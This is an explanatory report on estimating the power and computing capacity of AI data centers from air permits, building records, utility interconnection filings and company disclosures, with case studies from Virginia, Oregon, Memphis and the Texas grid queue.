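# Estimating AI compute supply from public permits, utility filings and company disclosures

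## What is a data center's capacity, and who tries to estimate it?

An AI data center is one or more buildings that house the computers companies use to train and run AI models. These computers contain specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or in-house designs such as Google's TPU. They use so much electricity that people in the industry usually describe a site's size in megawatts (MW) of power rather than by floor area or number of machines. The 96 sites in the research institute Epoch AI's open database range from under 50 MW, enough for a small city, to more than 1,000 MW.

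No single public database covers all data center locations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. That may change in the United States. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, began a voluntary pilot survey of 196 companies in three regions, and its head has confirmed that a mandatory national survey will follow, the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) reported. Until such a survey yields public figures, estimates of how much AI computing exists, and where, must rely on indirect evidence such as permits, utility filings and company disclosures.

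### The parts that leave a trace

The chips sit in cabinets called racks inside a data hall, usually the largest building on the site. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one common Nvidia rack is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Outsiders can't count the racks, but they can see most of the equipment that supplies power and removes heat, because it stands outdoors.

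Grid electricity arrives at a substation, where transformers change its voltage. In the United States, a substation is typically an open gray lot full of steel frames; in hot countries, it may be inside a building. Before a utility connects a very large new customer, the developer must submit a large-load request, which creates separate filings.

Data centers have backup generators, nearly always diesel, that take over when the main supply fails. Because these generators pollute the air, they normally need a permit, which makes them one of the best-documented parts of a site. In *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs*, the environmental group Sierra Club used state permits to find that the average data center in Virginia has around 20 backup generators, which average 2.5 MW each. Two dozen campuses had more than 100 generators.

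The wait for a grid connection has grown long, and some developers also build their main power supply on site, most often with natural gas turbines. This behind-the-meter power reaches the computers without passing through the public grid. Michael Thomas, who runs the tracking company Cleanview, identified 59 data centers whose developers planned their own power plants. Those data centers had about 90,000 MW of announced capacity. Turbines are larger than backup generators and have cylindrical exhaust stacks. Like the generators, they need air permits.

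In a modern AI hall, liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to a water loop, which carries it outdoors. There, an air-cooled chiller (in effect a large refrigerator with fans on top) may blow the heat away, or a cooling tower may release it by evaporating water. AI racks give off too much heat for ordinary air conditioning, so the cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. However, Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of chips.

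### One site, many megawatts

Suppose a developer builds a data center that can draw at most 100 MW in total. It would be fairly small for an AI site but big for a hyperscale data center, the kind of large facility that cloud companies run. *Coordinating Distributed AI Servers with Industrial Loads to Reduce Grid-Interconnection Needs* (2026) gives peak demands of 21 to 1,135 MW for 69 sites in Epoch AI's database, with a median of 182 MW. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) covers 403 American hyperscale data centers, which averaged 39.9 MW.

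The site and the developer's choices about applications, safety margins and spare generators are invented. The ratios in the lower half of the table come from published sources.

| Kind of megawatt | What it measures | The invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | All the developer's applications to utilities, added up | 240 MW |
| Contracted | What a utility has agreed to supply | 120 MW |
| Permitted | The backup generators a regulator has allowed | 110 MW |
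| Facility power | The most the whole site can draw, with cooling and losses | 100 MW |
| IT power | The part available to servers, networking and storage | 71 MW |
| Server power | The part the AI servers alone draw (some companies call it "compute power") | 63 MW |
| Chip power | The part for the AI chips inside those servers | 41 MW |
| Average draw | What the site uses over a year, on average | about 60 MW |

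The requested figure is the largest because the developer doesn't know which utility will connect the site first and has applied to two for 120 MW each. Developers often pursue several projects and mean to build only one. Analysts call the others "phantom projects", according to a Cleanview report quoted by the American Public Power Association. None of these filings is dishonest, but adding them up counts the same building twice.

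The operator in this example asks for 120 MW for a site that needs 100 because operators typically contract for the greatest demand a site could in theory reach, as *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains, and the capacity they ask for usually includes a design margin. The air permit covers 44 generators of 2.5 MW each, with 40 to carry the full load and four spares. A real permit can also understate a site's load, since the backup generators at some of the largest AI sites could carry only part of it.

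Analysts convert facility power to IT power by dividing it by peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), the ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. A 100 MW facility would therefore have 83 MW of IT power if Google or Amazon built it, but 71 MW if the builder were not one of the biggest cloud companies. Peak PUE is easy to confuse with ordinary PUE, which is the same ratio for energy used over a period and which companies publish much more often. Google's ordinary PUE averaged 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE tends to be a little higher because cooling machinery works hardest on the hottest days, so an analyst who divided 100 MW by 1.09 would get 92 MW of IT power, which is probably too high.

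Switches and management machines use some of the IT power, leaving 63 MW for the servers. Within the servers, ordinary processors, memory and networking use another share, leaving 41 MW for the AI chips. Epoch AI derives the ratios of IT power to server power (1.14) and server power to chip power (1.53) from Nvidia's specifications for a single family of servers, and real sites vary.

Average draw is the least certain entry in the table. Epoch AI puts it at 60–80% of capacity for the sites it covers. Guidi and colleagues ran four scenarios between 48% and 70% of facility power, with 58% as the central one. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) start instead from the grid connection. They estimate that data centers use about half of it, which for this site again comes to 60 MW. This agreement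 is slightly less reassuring than it looks, because current use of connections is "not well documented", according to Smith and colleagues. One reason, given by Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, is that the large cloud companies treat their loads as business secrets and rarely disclose them.

Some of the slack comes from spare equipment, idle time and maintenance, and some comes from the hardware's ratings. Vercellino and colleagues cite an experiment in which a server with Nvidia H100 chips, rated at 10.2 kilowatts, never drew more than 8.4 kilowatts while training AI models. "Load factor" here means average draw divided by maximum capacity, but utilities often divide by the highest demand the site has actually reached, which may be below capacity. Energy Central's *The Puzzle of Low Data Center Utilization Rates* gives an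 example in which a site with a 90% load factor in the utilities' sense uses only about 72% of its capacity. This would happen if the site's highest demand were 80% of capacity.

Researchers use the same term for different rows of the table. Smith and colleagues use "nameplate capacity" to mean the IT load a data center is designed to serve, while Guidi and colleagues use it to mean the power of the whole facility. The invented site's nameplate capacity would be 71 MW under the first definition and 100 MW under the second.

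Real sites show the same spread. For the Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, Cleanview lists a capacity of 2,202 MW, while Epoch AI gives 1,037 MW. Epoch AI's figure is IT power, which corresponds to roughly 1,240 MW of facility power at the ratio it usually uses for Amazon. The remaining difference of about 960 MW is probably capacity that hasn't been built yet, since Cleanview follows projects from the first permit onward and Epoch AI's figure covers only operational capacity, meaning chips that are installed, powered and ready for use. A site can have zero operational capacity even when it has a figure for every other measure in the table.

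### From a document to computing capacity

People who study AI mostly want to know how much computing a site can do, so they need a common unit. One such unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, measured by its peak speed at arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. A newer chip with twice that peak speed counts as two H100e, regardless of how fast it runs in practice.

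Estimating H100e from a public record takes a chain of inferences. Suppose an analyst has only the invented site's air permit, which lists 44 generators of 2.5 MW each. The analyst guesses that four are spares, which gives 100 MW of facility power, then divides by a peak PUE to get IT power. To estimate the number of chips, the analyst also needs the power each chip uses and the type of chip, which they may have to infer from the owner's known purchases. They then convert the number of chips to H100e using the manufacturer's data sheet. Finally, they use construction progress or a schedule in the filings to estimate when the capacity will be available.

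Errors at each step of the estimate multiply. An analyst who counted all 44 generators as load and assumed a peak PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4 would estimate 28% more chips from the same permit, and neither choice is unreasonable. The type of chip can matter more than either. Amazon's New Carlisle site has the most IT power of any site that Epoch AI knows of, but it ranks third in computing, with 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the data center of Elon Musk's AI company, has 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e, which is about 50% more computing per megawatt. Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, while Musk's company mainly buys from Nvidia.

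Analysts sometimes work through this chain in a different order. Someone who counts cooling units in a satellite image estimates IT power first, then scales that up to get facility power. When a company announces how many chips it has installed, an analyst can work back from the chips to the megawatts. Epoch AI trusts this method more than counting cooling units, but it seldom has the chip numbers to use it.

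### Who makes the estimates

Epoch AI comes closest to asking directly how much AI computing there is, who owns it, and when it starts up. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented Epoch AI's database on November 4, 2025, with 13 American sites and the stated aim of helping the public, researchers, policymakers and investors understand the scale of construction. The database now covers 96 sites, some of them abroad, with a combined 15,100 MW of IT power and 19,600 MW of facility power. Epoch AI publishes its formulas and default assumptions and lets anyone reuse the data, although it also sells custom research.

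SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, works on a much larger scale and for paying clients. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 6,000 facilities, with forecasts to 2032, and measures "critical IT power", the industry's usual name for IT power. The buyers are cloud companies watching their competitors, equipment makers planning production, and investors. They mainly want to know what will limit the build-out (power, buildings, memory or chips) and which operators will run short. The firm says what kinds of evidence it uses (property records, permits, freedom-of-information requests, satellite images) but gives the site-by-site results only to subscribers, in an Excel workbook.

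Cleanview tries to identify which projects exist. It lists 4,649 data centers on 1,567 American campuses. This total isn't comparable to Epoch AI's 96, because Cleanview counts each building separately, covers data centers of every kind, and includes many projects that are still plans. It sells access to analysts, business development teams, investors and journalists, but has made a significant portion of the data free. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how three people spent most of a summer going through state environmental permits, developers' websites, investor presentations and local news, because data centers, unlike power plants, have no public queue to download.

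The news outlet Business Insider used the permits to examine a different question, who bears the costs of the boom, according to its Online Journalism Awards entry for *The true cost of data centers*. Its June 2026 update counted 176 newly permitted data centers in 2025. If every data center permitted so far ran, they would together use between 224 and 359 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, according to figures reported by Digital Today. This estimate covers the energy use of data centers of all kinds and does not include the chips in them.

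Most academic and institutional studies also estimate energy use or its consequences. Guidi and colleagues estimated carbon emissions. The 403 facilities in their study would use about 141 TWh a year at full power, or 82 TWh at 58% of that, the central scenario. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) used generator permits to find data centers for a study of electricity rates. Smith and colleagues start with shipments of servers and chips, add information on the types and locations of data centers, and estimate that all American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, bases the scenarios in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) on operating, unfinished and announced projects. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, warns against treating the EPRI and Berkeley numbers as competing measurements of the same thing, since announcements are claims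 on future power while chip shipments are hardware that somebody has bought.

Outsiders can't always repeat these studies, even though the methods are published. Smith and colleagues take their shipment figures from commercial market research firms, and Guidi and colleagues get much of their information about individual sites from private providers.

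## What do air and building permits reveal?

Permits are among the few data center records that anyone can read without a subscription. A developer needs several before a site can open, including county approval of the land use and state approval of the generators. The air permit for the backup generators is usually the most useful for estimating power.

### Why a backup generator needs a permit

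Backup generators need air permits because diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and fine particles. A single emergency engine would add little pollution because it seldom runs. *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (Ehrlich, 2026) puts routine use in Oregon at about 12 hours a year. But a big site may have hundreds of engines that all start together in a blackout, so regulators have to consider what the whole fleet could emit. Virginia limits each emergency engine to 500 hours a year, including tests and real emergencies, according to Trinity Consultants' *Virginia Department of Environmental Quality Releases Three Air Permitting Guidance Documents* (2025).

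To calculate those emissions, a regulator needs to know the number of engines and the power of each, so the application lists both. It usually also includes the owner's name, the emission limits the owner will accept, and blueprints or a site plan showing the buildings and the position of the engines. Virginia also expects a testing schedule. Some files are long, and Cleanview found 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project in a Texas permit database, under the name Longhorn Data Center.

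Air permits for data centers are unusually easy to find in Virginia. Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026), a list from the state's environmental regulator, gives the name, county, registration number and issue date for each permit. To find the number of engines, a researcher has to open the permit itself. Amazon's entries name individual buildings, and one permit in Loudoun County covers seven of them. Other names, such as Nova Mango Farms LLC, don't indicate who will use the site. Many permit holders, including Visa, Freddie Mac, two hospital groups and US Customs and Border Protection, have no obvious connection to AI. An air permit is therefore poor evidence of what a building's computers do, though it is good evidence that the building has backup power.

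Counting sites takes some care because one "site" in the records may be a single building or most of a campus. Virginia treats two neighboring data centers with the same owner as one source of pollution if they are less than an eighth of a mile apart, and normally as two if they are more than a quarter of a mile apart.

### From engines to megawatts

Forty 2.5 MW generators add up to 100 MW of permitted capacity, but some are usually spares. Engineers use N for the number of generators needed to carry the full load. An N+1 site has one extra, so it can still carry the full load if any one generator fails. An N+2 site has two extra, and a 2N site has two complete sets.

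The load estimate also depends on how the operator groups the engines. If all 40 serve the site as a single pool, N+1 means that 39 of them, or 97.5 MW, match the load. If the operator instead divides the site into eight blocks of five engines, each with its own spare, only 32 engines, or 80 MW, match the load, and an engineer could still call the design N+1. Under 2N, the figure would be 50 MW. An analyst who has only the engine list can't tell which design the operator chose, so the load could be anywhere from 50 to 97.5 MW.

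According to Trinity Consultants, Virginia's regulator regards N+1 and N+2 as the usual backup designs. *Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 study by the state legislature's research agency, JLARC, reports that operators said 0 to 25% of their backup capacity is typically redundant. At that level of redundancy, 40 generators with a combined capacity of 100 MW would support 75 to 100 MW.

That would be the load of a finished and full site, though. JLARC used permitted generator capacity to map the size of Virginia's data centers, and warned that this capacity exceeds their current needs, partly because it reflects full build-out, which many sites haven't reached. JLARC also found that a campus can take five years or more to complete.

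At some of the largest AI sites, backup capacity instead leads to an underestimate, because the developer installs far less backup than the load. Much AI work can tolerate an outage, unlike a bank's payment system. A company training a model saves its progress at intervals, so in a power cut it loses only the work since the last save. The operator may therefore back up the cooling pumps, network and storage but not the AI chips. A site with its own gas turbines also needs less diesel backup.

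Pollution limits also give developers a reason to limit how many generators they seek permits for. In Northern Virginia, according to Trinity Consultants, data centers must keep their permitted emissions below 100 tons a year to avoid the rules for major polluters. A standard emergency engine may emit 6 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour, or about 20 kilograms an hour for a 2.5 MW generator at full power. At that rate, 100 tons allows roughly 4,500 engine-hours a year. With 40 generators, each could run for more than 110 hours. A 1,000 MW site would need at least 400 generators, and each could run for only 11 hours, less than the 12 hours of routine maintenance in Oregon. The actual limit is looser because tests at partial power emit less, and cleaner engines would allow still more hours. For applications received since July 2026, Virginia requires the pollution controls used on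 cleaner engines by default, even for emergency engines.

The generator method therefore suits ordinary cloud data centers better than the giant AI campuses that people most want to measure.

### Business Insider's national estimate

Business Insider applied the method nationwide. Its reporters requested permits from all 50 states and Washington, DC, and identified 1,240 data centers. They assumed each site's maximum demand was 50–80% of its generator capacity, then halved that to estimate average use. For the site with 40 generators, this gives a maximum demand of 50–80 MW and an average of 25–40 MW, or 219–350 gigawatt-hours a year. The designs above would produce similar percentages, 50% for 2N and 80% for N+1 in blocks of five.

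Together, the 1,240 data centers would use between 149.6 and 239.3 TWh a year if all of them ran. The June 2026 update raised this estimate by half, to the 224.3–358.8 TWh that Digital Today reported.

Running Business Insider's calculation backward gives a starting generator capacity of about 68,000 MW in the first version and 102,000 MW in the update. The original 1,240 data centers therefore averaged 55 MW of generators each. If the 176 data centers that received permits in 2025 accounted for the whole increase, they would average more than 190 MW. Some of the increase probably came from expansions of older sites, but even if half of it did, the new data centers would average nearly twice as much backup capacity as the original ones.

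The estimate depends as much on the multipliers as on the permits. If Business Insider had used the 75–100% that follows from JLARC's interviews with operators instead of 50–80%, the updated range would have been about 336–449 TWh. The method also applies the same percentages to every site, so it can't account for unusual designs. The resulting errors may partly cancel in a total for more than a thousand data centers, but not in an estimate for a single site.

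### Amazon's objection, and a test in Virginia

Ehrlich, a reporter at Oregon Public Broadcasting, used state permits to list every generator at Amazon's 14 data centers in the Lower Umatilla Basin and calculate how much pollution they could release in a regional blackout. Amazon said its own numbers were significantly lower than the early results but didn't explain why. Ehrlich then found and corrected an error, and asked outside experts how much power the sites would need and how many generators would have to run to supply it. Amazon didn't challenge the math in the final version, though it had also disputed that such a blackout was likely.

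Outsiders can't settle the matter in Oregon because Amazon didn't explain its numbers. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, is a better test. *Proposed Increase to Data Center Diesel Generator Use*, a late-2025 appeal from the conservation group Piedmont Environmental Council, reports 4,700 permitted generators in the eastern part of the county alone, with a total capacity of 12,000 MW.

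Meter readings would be the best comparison for this, but the available load figures are weaker. JLARC gives about 5,050 MW for all of Virginia's data centers, which is a forecast of 2024 peak load that the utilities made in August 2023. It attributes roughly half of the data centers' energy use to Loudoun, which implies about 2,500 MW for the county. Mike Turner, who represents Ashburn on the county's board of supervisors, gives a higher number. His *Data Center Growth and Energy Constraints* (2025) lists Loudoun's power consumption in 2024 as 4,140 MW and labels it "actual", but the footnote cites a JLARC chart of operational capacity across the whole Northern Virginia market, which also includes Fairfax and Prince William counties. In slides for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Rural Community Action Assembly*, Turner added a figure of 5,330 MW for 2025, also labeled "actual",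 without a separate source.

| Loudoun County | MW | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted generators, late 2025 | 12,000 | Eastern part of the county only |
| Transmission lines into the county | 9,300 | Turner's estimate of what they can carry |
| Maximum demand by Business Insider's method | 6,000–9,600 | 50–80% of the permitted generators |
| Turner's figure for 2025 | 5,330 | Called "actual", source unclear |
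| Turner's figure for 2024 | 4,140 | Probably the capacity of the wider region |
| Half of JLARC's statewide figure, 2024 | about 2,500 | A utility forecast |

Business Insider's percentages would put the maximum demand in eastern Loudoun at two to four times the figure derived from JLARC. Growth explains some of the gap, since the generator count is more than a year newer than the load forecast, but it can't explain all of it. If Turner is right about the transmission lines, the county couldn't import 12,000 MW today. Many of the permitted generators must be spares or belong to buildings that are unfinished or partly empty.

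So an objection like Amazon's is right about Loudoun, at least about how much power the data centers draw now, but it is weaker against the national estimate. Smith and colleagues estimated 192 TWh for 2024, which is almost exactly in the middle of Business Insider's first range. For 2025, E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* reports 256 TWh, from the International Data Center Authority, and McCarthy (2026) reports nearly 313 TWh, from the Energy Institute's annual review. Both figures are inside the updated range.

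This agreement is a little suspicious, because Business Insider's total is for a future in which every permitted site is running, so it should be well above current use. A plausible explanation is that two errors offset each other. Unbuilt sites raise the total, while missing permits and the rather low percentages lower it.

Permitted emissions can also be mistaken for a measure of computing capacity. Piedmont Environmental Council, citing JLARC, writes that data centers use only 7% of their permitted capacity, but JLARC's 7% is a share of permitted emissions and mostly reflects how seldom the generators run. A data center can run at full power all year and emit very little from its generators because the grid supplies its electricity. Damian Pitt and colleagues at Virginia Commonwealth University mapped permitted and actual pollution from 138 data centers in Northern Virginia, which is useful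 for public health but almost no help in estimating computing.

Generator counts from different groups are also hard to compare. The Piedmont Environmental Council reported nearly 9,000 permitted generators in Virginia in late 2025. By August 2026, the Virginia Conservation Network (2026) had counted more than 13,000 from the same regulator's records. The state issued dozens of permits in between, but a rise of over 40% in less than a year may also mean that the two groups counted differently.

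### What other permits measure

A turbine permit covers a site's main power supply, so it should be closer to the real load than a diesel permit. But many sites with turbines also have a grid connection. Particle.news' *xAI Wins Permit to Operate Gas Turbines at Memphis Supercomputer Site* reports that the county approved 15 gas turbines, with a combined output of up to 247 MW, for Colossus 1, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI had also asked the local utility for 300 MW. Adding the two gives 547 MW, but the Federation of American Scientists cites an expected capacity of 300 MW for the whole site. An analyst has to find out whether the turbines add to the grid supply, replace it until it arrives, or serve as backup.

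Cooling towers can also need air permits, because the mist that escapes from them carries dissolved minerals. If the permit lists how much water a tower circulates, an engineer can estimate the most heat it could remove. That helps in estimating a data center's power use, since nearly all the electricity it uses ends up as heat. Permits to withdraw or discharge water are a weaker guide, because a site that cools by evaporation may use far more water than one with the same chips and a sealed loop. Local governments don't always have the developer's estimate of water use. JLARC recommended in 2024 that Virginia expressly authorize them to require one.

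Building permits and construction registrations are better for dates and floor area. Texas, for example, requires owners to register most commercial building projects with a state agency. The public entry gives an estimated cost, a floor area, and planned start and completion dates. These are the owner's forecasts, made before most of the work is done. Later filings for the same campus can help date its later phases. If a record gives only a start date, adding JLARC's figure of 12 to 18 months for a single building gives a rough completion date.

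The air permit is a poor guide to when construction starts. Virginia lets a developer grade the land and build the server hall before it issues the permit, as long as the hall doesn't house the generators. The developer needs the permit before laying foundations for the generators or running them. The issue date is therefore the earliest a site could legally have working backup power, but the server hall might by then be nearly finished or not yet begun.

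Floor area is a poor guide to power demand. Virginia's data centers have about 63 million square feet and, by JLARC's figure, need 5,050 MW, or 80 watts per square foot. Turner describes a proposal for 2.9 million square feet and 600 MW that Loudoun's supervisors rejected in 2024. At the state average, that much floor area would need about 230 MW. The proposal called for more than twice the average power per square foot, as one would expect from a design for AI. The supervisors eventually accepted a building of 1.3 million square feet and about 100 MW, which is close to the state average per square foot.

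How early a data center project appears in land-use records depends on the approval it needs. Zoning rules in Virginia may allow a data center by right, meaning without special approval, or only after elected officials grant a special permit or rezone the land. Special permits often involve a public hearing, and rezoning always does, so these projects tend to appear early in meeting papers and the local press. A by-right project may leave little trace until the developer applies for a building permit. Loudoun County ended by-right data centers in March 2025, so new proposals there should now appear sooner. A zoning map is less informative than a hearing because it shows only where someone could build.

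In a tax agreement, a developer typically promises to invest a certain amount by a certain date in return for tax relief. Amazon's agreement with Virginia, for example, is for $35 billion of data centers in new locations by 2040. Converting these dollar amounts to megawatts requires several assumptions. JLARC found that construction accounts for only about 20% of data center investment in the state, while computing and mechanical equipment accounts for 68%. Owners also replace their servers every few years, so a second round of spending may add no power capacity.

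Unlike these records, property tax revenue in Virginia rises when a data center's owner installs computers, because local governments tax the equipment as well as the building. Loudoun County expected $895 million from data centers in fiscal 2025, but that total covers every owner in the county and can't be split by site.

### Permits for things that never get built

A developer can hold a permit without building anything. Most data centers in Virginia have minor air permits, which lapse if construction doesn't begin within 18 months or stops for that long, although the developer can ask for an extension. A researcher who adds up permits without checking for construction will count some that have expired.

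More often, the plan changes. The number after the hyphen in a Virginia registration identifies the application, and for one group of Amazon buildings in Prince William County it has reached 23. Some owners have several permits on the list for the same site. Visa, for example, has four for a site in Loudoun, issued between 2007 and 2011. Only the text of the permits shows whether a new permit replaces the engines in an old one or adds to them, and an analyst who guesses wrong will count the same generators twice or leave some out. That text may also be missing. Oregon withheld Google's generator list as a trade secret at the company's request.

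### Turbines without a permit

Permits can also miss equipment that is already running. For example, Colossus 1 began operating in June 2024, and xAI brought in temporary gas turbines because it couldn't get enough grid power at first. On March 31, 2025, a plane chartered for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented local opponents, photographed the site, and observers counted 35 turbines, while xAI was seeking a permit for 15.

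According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), xAI installed all 35 turbines without permits, and the county approved 15 turbines on July 2, 2025. The Memphis newspaper Tri-State Defender reports that the permit was for permanent turbines, and that the temporary ones had run under a 364-day exemption. The Federation of American Scientists therefore appears to be wrong that xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines from 2024. It describes the other 20 as a clear violation.

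Whether the exemption applied is still unresolved. The law center called the installation unlawful. The county health department's lawyer said federal regulators had told the department that temporary turbines didn't need permits, while xAI's own lawyer described the law as "clear as mud". In December 2025, the county's air pollution board voted 6–1 against an appeal by a local group and the NAACP, a civil rights organization. The law center's attorneys said the board had dismissed the case without considering its merits. Akers reports in *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving Memphis xAI data center* that neighbors have since brought a federal class action against the company.

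By then most of the turbines were gone. A satellite image from July 1, 2025, the day before the permit, showed at least 24, and one from October showed 12. xAI told the television station WREG that it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines and was running only those covered by the permit. A turbine count based on the permit would have been about right in October but would have missed more than half of the turbines in March.

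The company repeated the approach on a much larger scale at Colossus 2, also in Memphis. Its main power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators decided that portable equipment could run for up to a year without air permits. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there by July 2026, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. The plant's capacity was about 1,775 MW. Epoch AI puts the data center's IT power at 946 MW, or roughly 1,300 MW of facility power at the ratio it normally assumes for such companies. The rest of the plant's capacity may be spare turbines or power for chips that hadn't arrived.

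The NAACP sued xAI over the Southaven turbines in April 2026, calling them an unpermitted power plant. Stan (2026) reported on November 1, in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, that the company had failed to get the case dismissed. A court may therefore still decide whether a plant of this size can operate without an air permit. A search of Mississippi's air permits for Colossus 2's power supply would have missed the temporary turbines, although state inspectors had counted them.

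## What do utility and grid filings reveal?

A developer who wants power from the grid must apply years ahead, and each step leaves a record at the utility, the grid operator or the state utility commission. Unlike air permits, these records cover the site's own electricity demand, so analysts don't have to estimate it from the backup generators. A developer may request megawatts in an early application with little commitment to using them, but a signed contract can require it to pay for megawatts the site never uses.

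### From first request to forecast

The first record is the large-load request, in which the developer gives the utility a location, a maximum demand and a schedule for reaching it. The maximum demand is requested capacity, often for a date many years away. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of that state's grid. Its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) mentions 137 new requests totaling about 140,000 MW by 2036. A request commits the developer to very little. Compute Law Blog puts the fee for studying one in Texas at $14,000, which is trivial next to the cost of a data center.

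The utility then does an interconnection study to find out how much of the demand its lines and substations could serve, and what it would have to build to serve the rest. The amount approved can be lower than the amount requested. In the Texas figures, any megawatts that ERCOT doesn't approve return to the category of requests without studies, so one project can appear in two categories. A finished study is evidence that engineers have looked at the site in detail, but the developer may still have no tenant and no money to build.

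If the grid needs reinforcing, the utility applies to build a substation or a transmission line. The application gives the location and cost, but often not the customer's demand. ERCOT's *System Planning Monthly Status Update* (2026) lists a $333.7 million "Large Load Additions Project" from San Antonio's city utility with no customer names or megawatts. Cost is a poor guide to data center demand, because new lines also serve other customers and some large loads aren't data centers. Two of the listed projects are for ammonia plants. When an application does include megawatts, the figure is usually what the equipment can carry. The commitment becomes much firmer once construction starts, especially if the developer has paid for it.

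The supply contract gives contracted capacity. When a utility's standard rates don't suit a customer this large, it asks the state commission to approve a special contract or tariff. Testimony in the case is public, although the parties often seal the most useful pages. The reliability of the capacity figure depends on what the developer owes if the load never appears. According to Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, the tariff that AEP Ohio, the utility serving Columbus, introduced in 2025 requires data centers to pay for at least 85% of their requested capacity over 12 years. The invented site from the first section, with a contract for 120 MW, would have to pay for 102 MW, slightly more than it could ever draw, so its developer would have good reason to request less.

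Even a firm contract is weak evidence of when new load will connect. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that AEP's Texas subsidiary had contracts for 41,000 MW of new load through 2030, mostly data centers, but the company noted that the timing depends on the availability of resources.

Finally, utilities and grid operators combine these records into a load forecast. The forecast gives the expected peak demand of a whole territory, not the power of a single site, and it is not binding on anyone. Its accuracy depends on the requests behind it. ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026 had a future peak of 367,790 MW, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. That is four times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served. ERCOT has since postponed its long-term forecast until it has checked which large loads are real.

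### What a substation can carry

A substation is more informative than a request because somebody has paid for it and its transformers have a maximum rating. Engineers state this rating in megavolt-amperes (MVA) and convert it to megawatts by multiplying by the power factor, the share of the flow that does useful work, which is usually close to 1 for a data center.

Suppose the invented 100 MW site has a substation with three transformers of 65 MVA each. At a power factor of 0.95, they could carry about 185 MW. But utilities normally design a substation to serve its load with one transformer out of service. Any two of these can carry about 124 MW, which is enough for the 120 MW in the contract. An analyst who added up all three ratings would overestimate the site's facility power by 85%. Many transformers also have more than one rating, and the highest applies only when their cooling fans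 are running.

The rating is also a ceiling because a utility usually builds the substation for the finished campus and then supplies power in stages as the buildings fill. In August 2026, 17 large data centers and cryptocurrency mines in Texas had cleared every step except ERCOT's final approval to connect and start drawing power. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) lists 6,608 MW as their total expected peak demand over five years. Such a site might use only a small fraction of its share on the day it connects.

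Analysts who lack the ratings can sometimes count the transformers in satellite images. They first have to check that the site is a substation. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a switchyard, which reroutes power without changing its voltage, looks similar but usually has no visible transformers.

An analyst can estimate the planned power supply for xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis from two published substation ratings and the company's power request. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, has given capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two substations serving the site, a total of 158 MW. xAI had asked the utility for 300 MW, which is 142 MW more. That difference is close to the size of the larger substation, so a reasonable guess is that the full plan includes a third substation of about 150 MW, for a total of 308 MW.

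This inference is good evidence of the plan but weak evidence of what was running at any given time. It assumes that the utility would meet the request in full and use two substations of the same size. The number of turbines at the site fell during 2025, which supports the inference slightly, since xAI would need fewer as more grid power arrived. However, the limit in its new air permit gave xAI a separate reason to remove them.

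### Why requests outrun construction

Texas has the longest list of requests with public totals. ERCOT's queue grew from 63,000 MW at the end of 2024 to about 226,000 MW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By August 2026 it had reached an estimated 474,000 MW, about 90% of it for data centers (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That month, ERCOT's chief executive showed state legislators a breakdown that adds up to 498,000 MW (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*).

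The newest figures cover only Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas and much of northern and western Texas. On September 30, it had requests for 293,000 MW of data centers, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). Oncor's system has never carried more than 33,300 MW, and the record for the whole ERCOT grid, set in July, is 91,100 MW.

Data Center Frontier gives the stages for April 2026, when the queue stood at 445,800 MW:

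| Stage | MW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321,000 | 72% |
| Studies under ERCOT review | 93,700 | 21% |
| Studies approved | 22,000 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3,200 | 0.7% |
| Seen operating | 5,900 | 1.3% |

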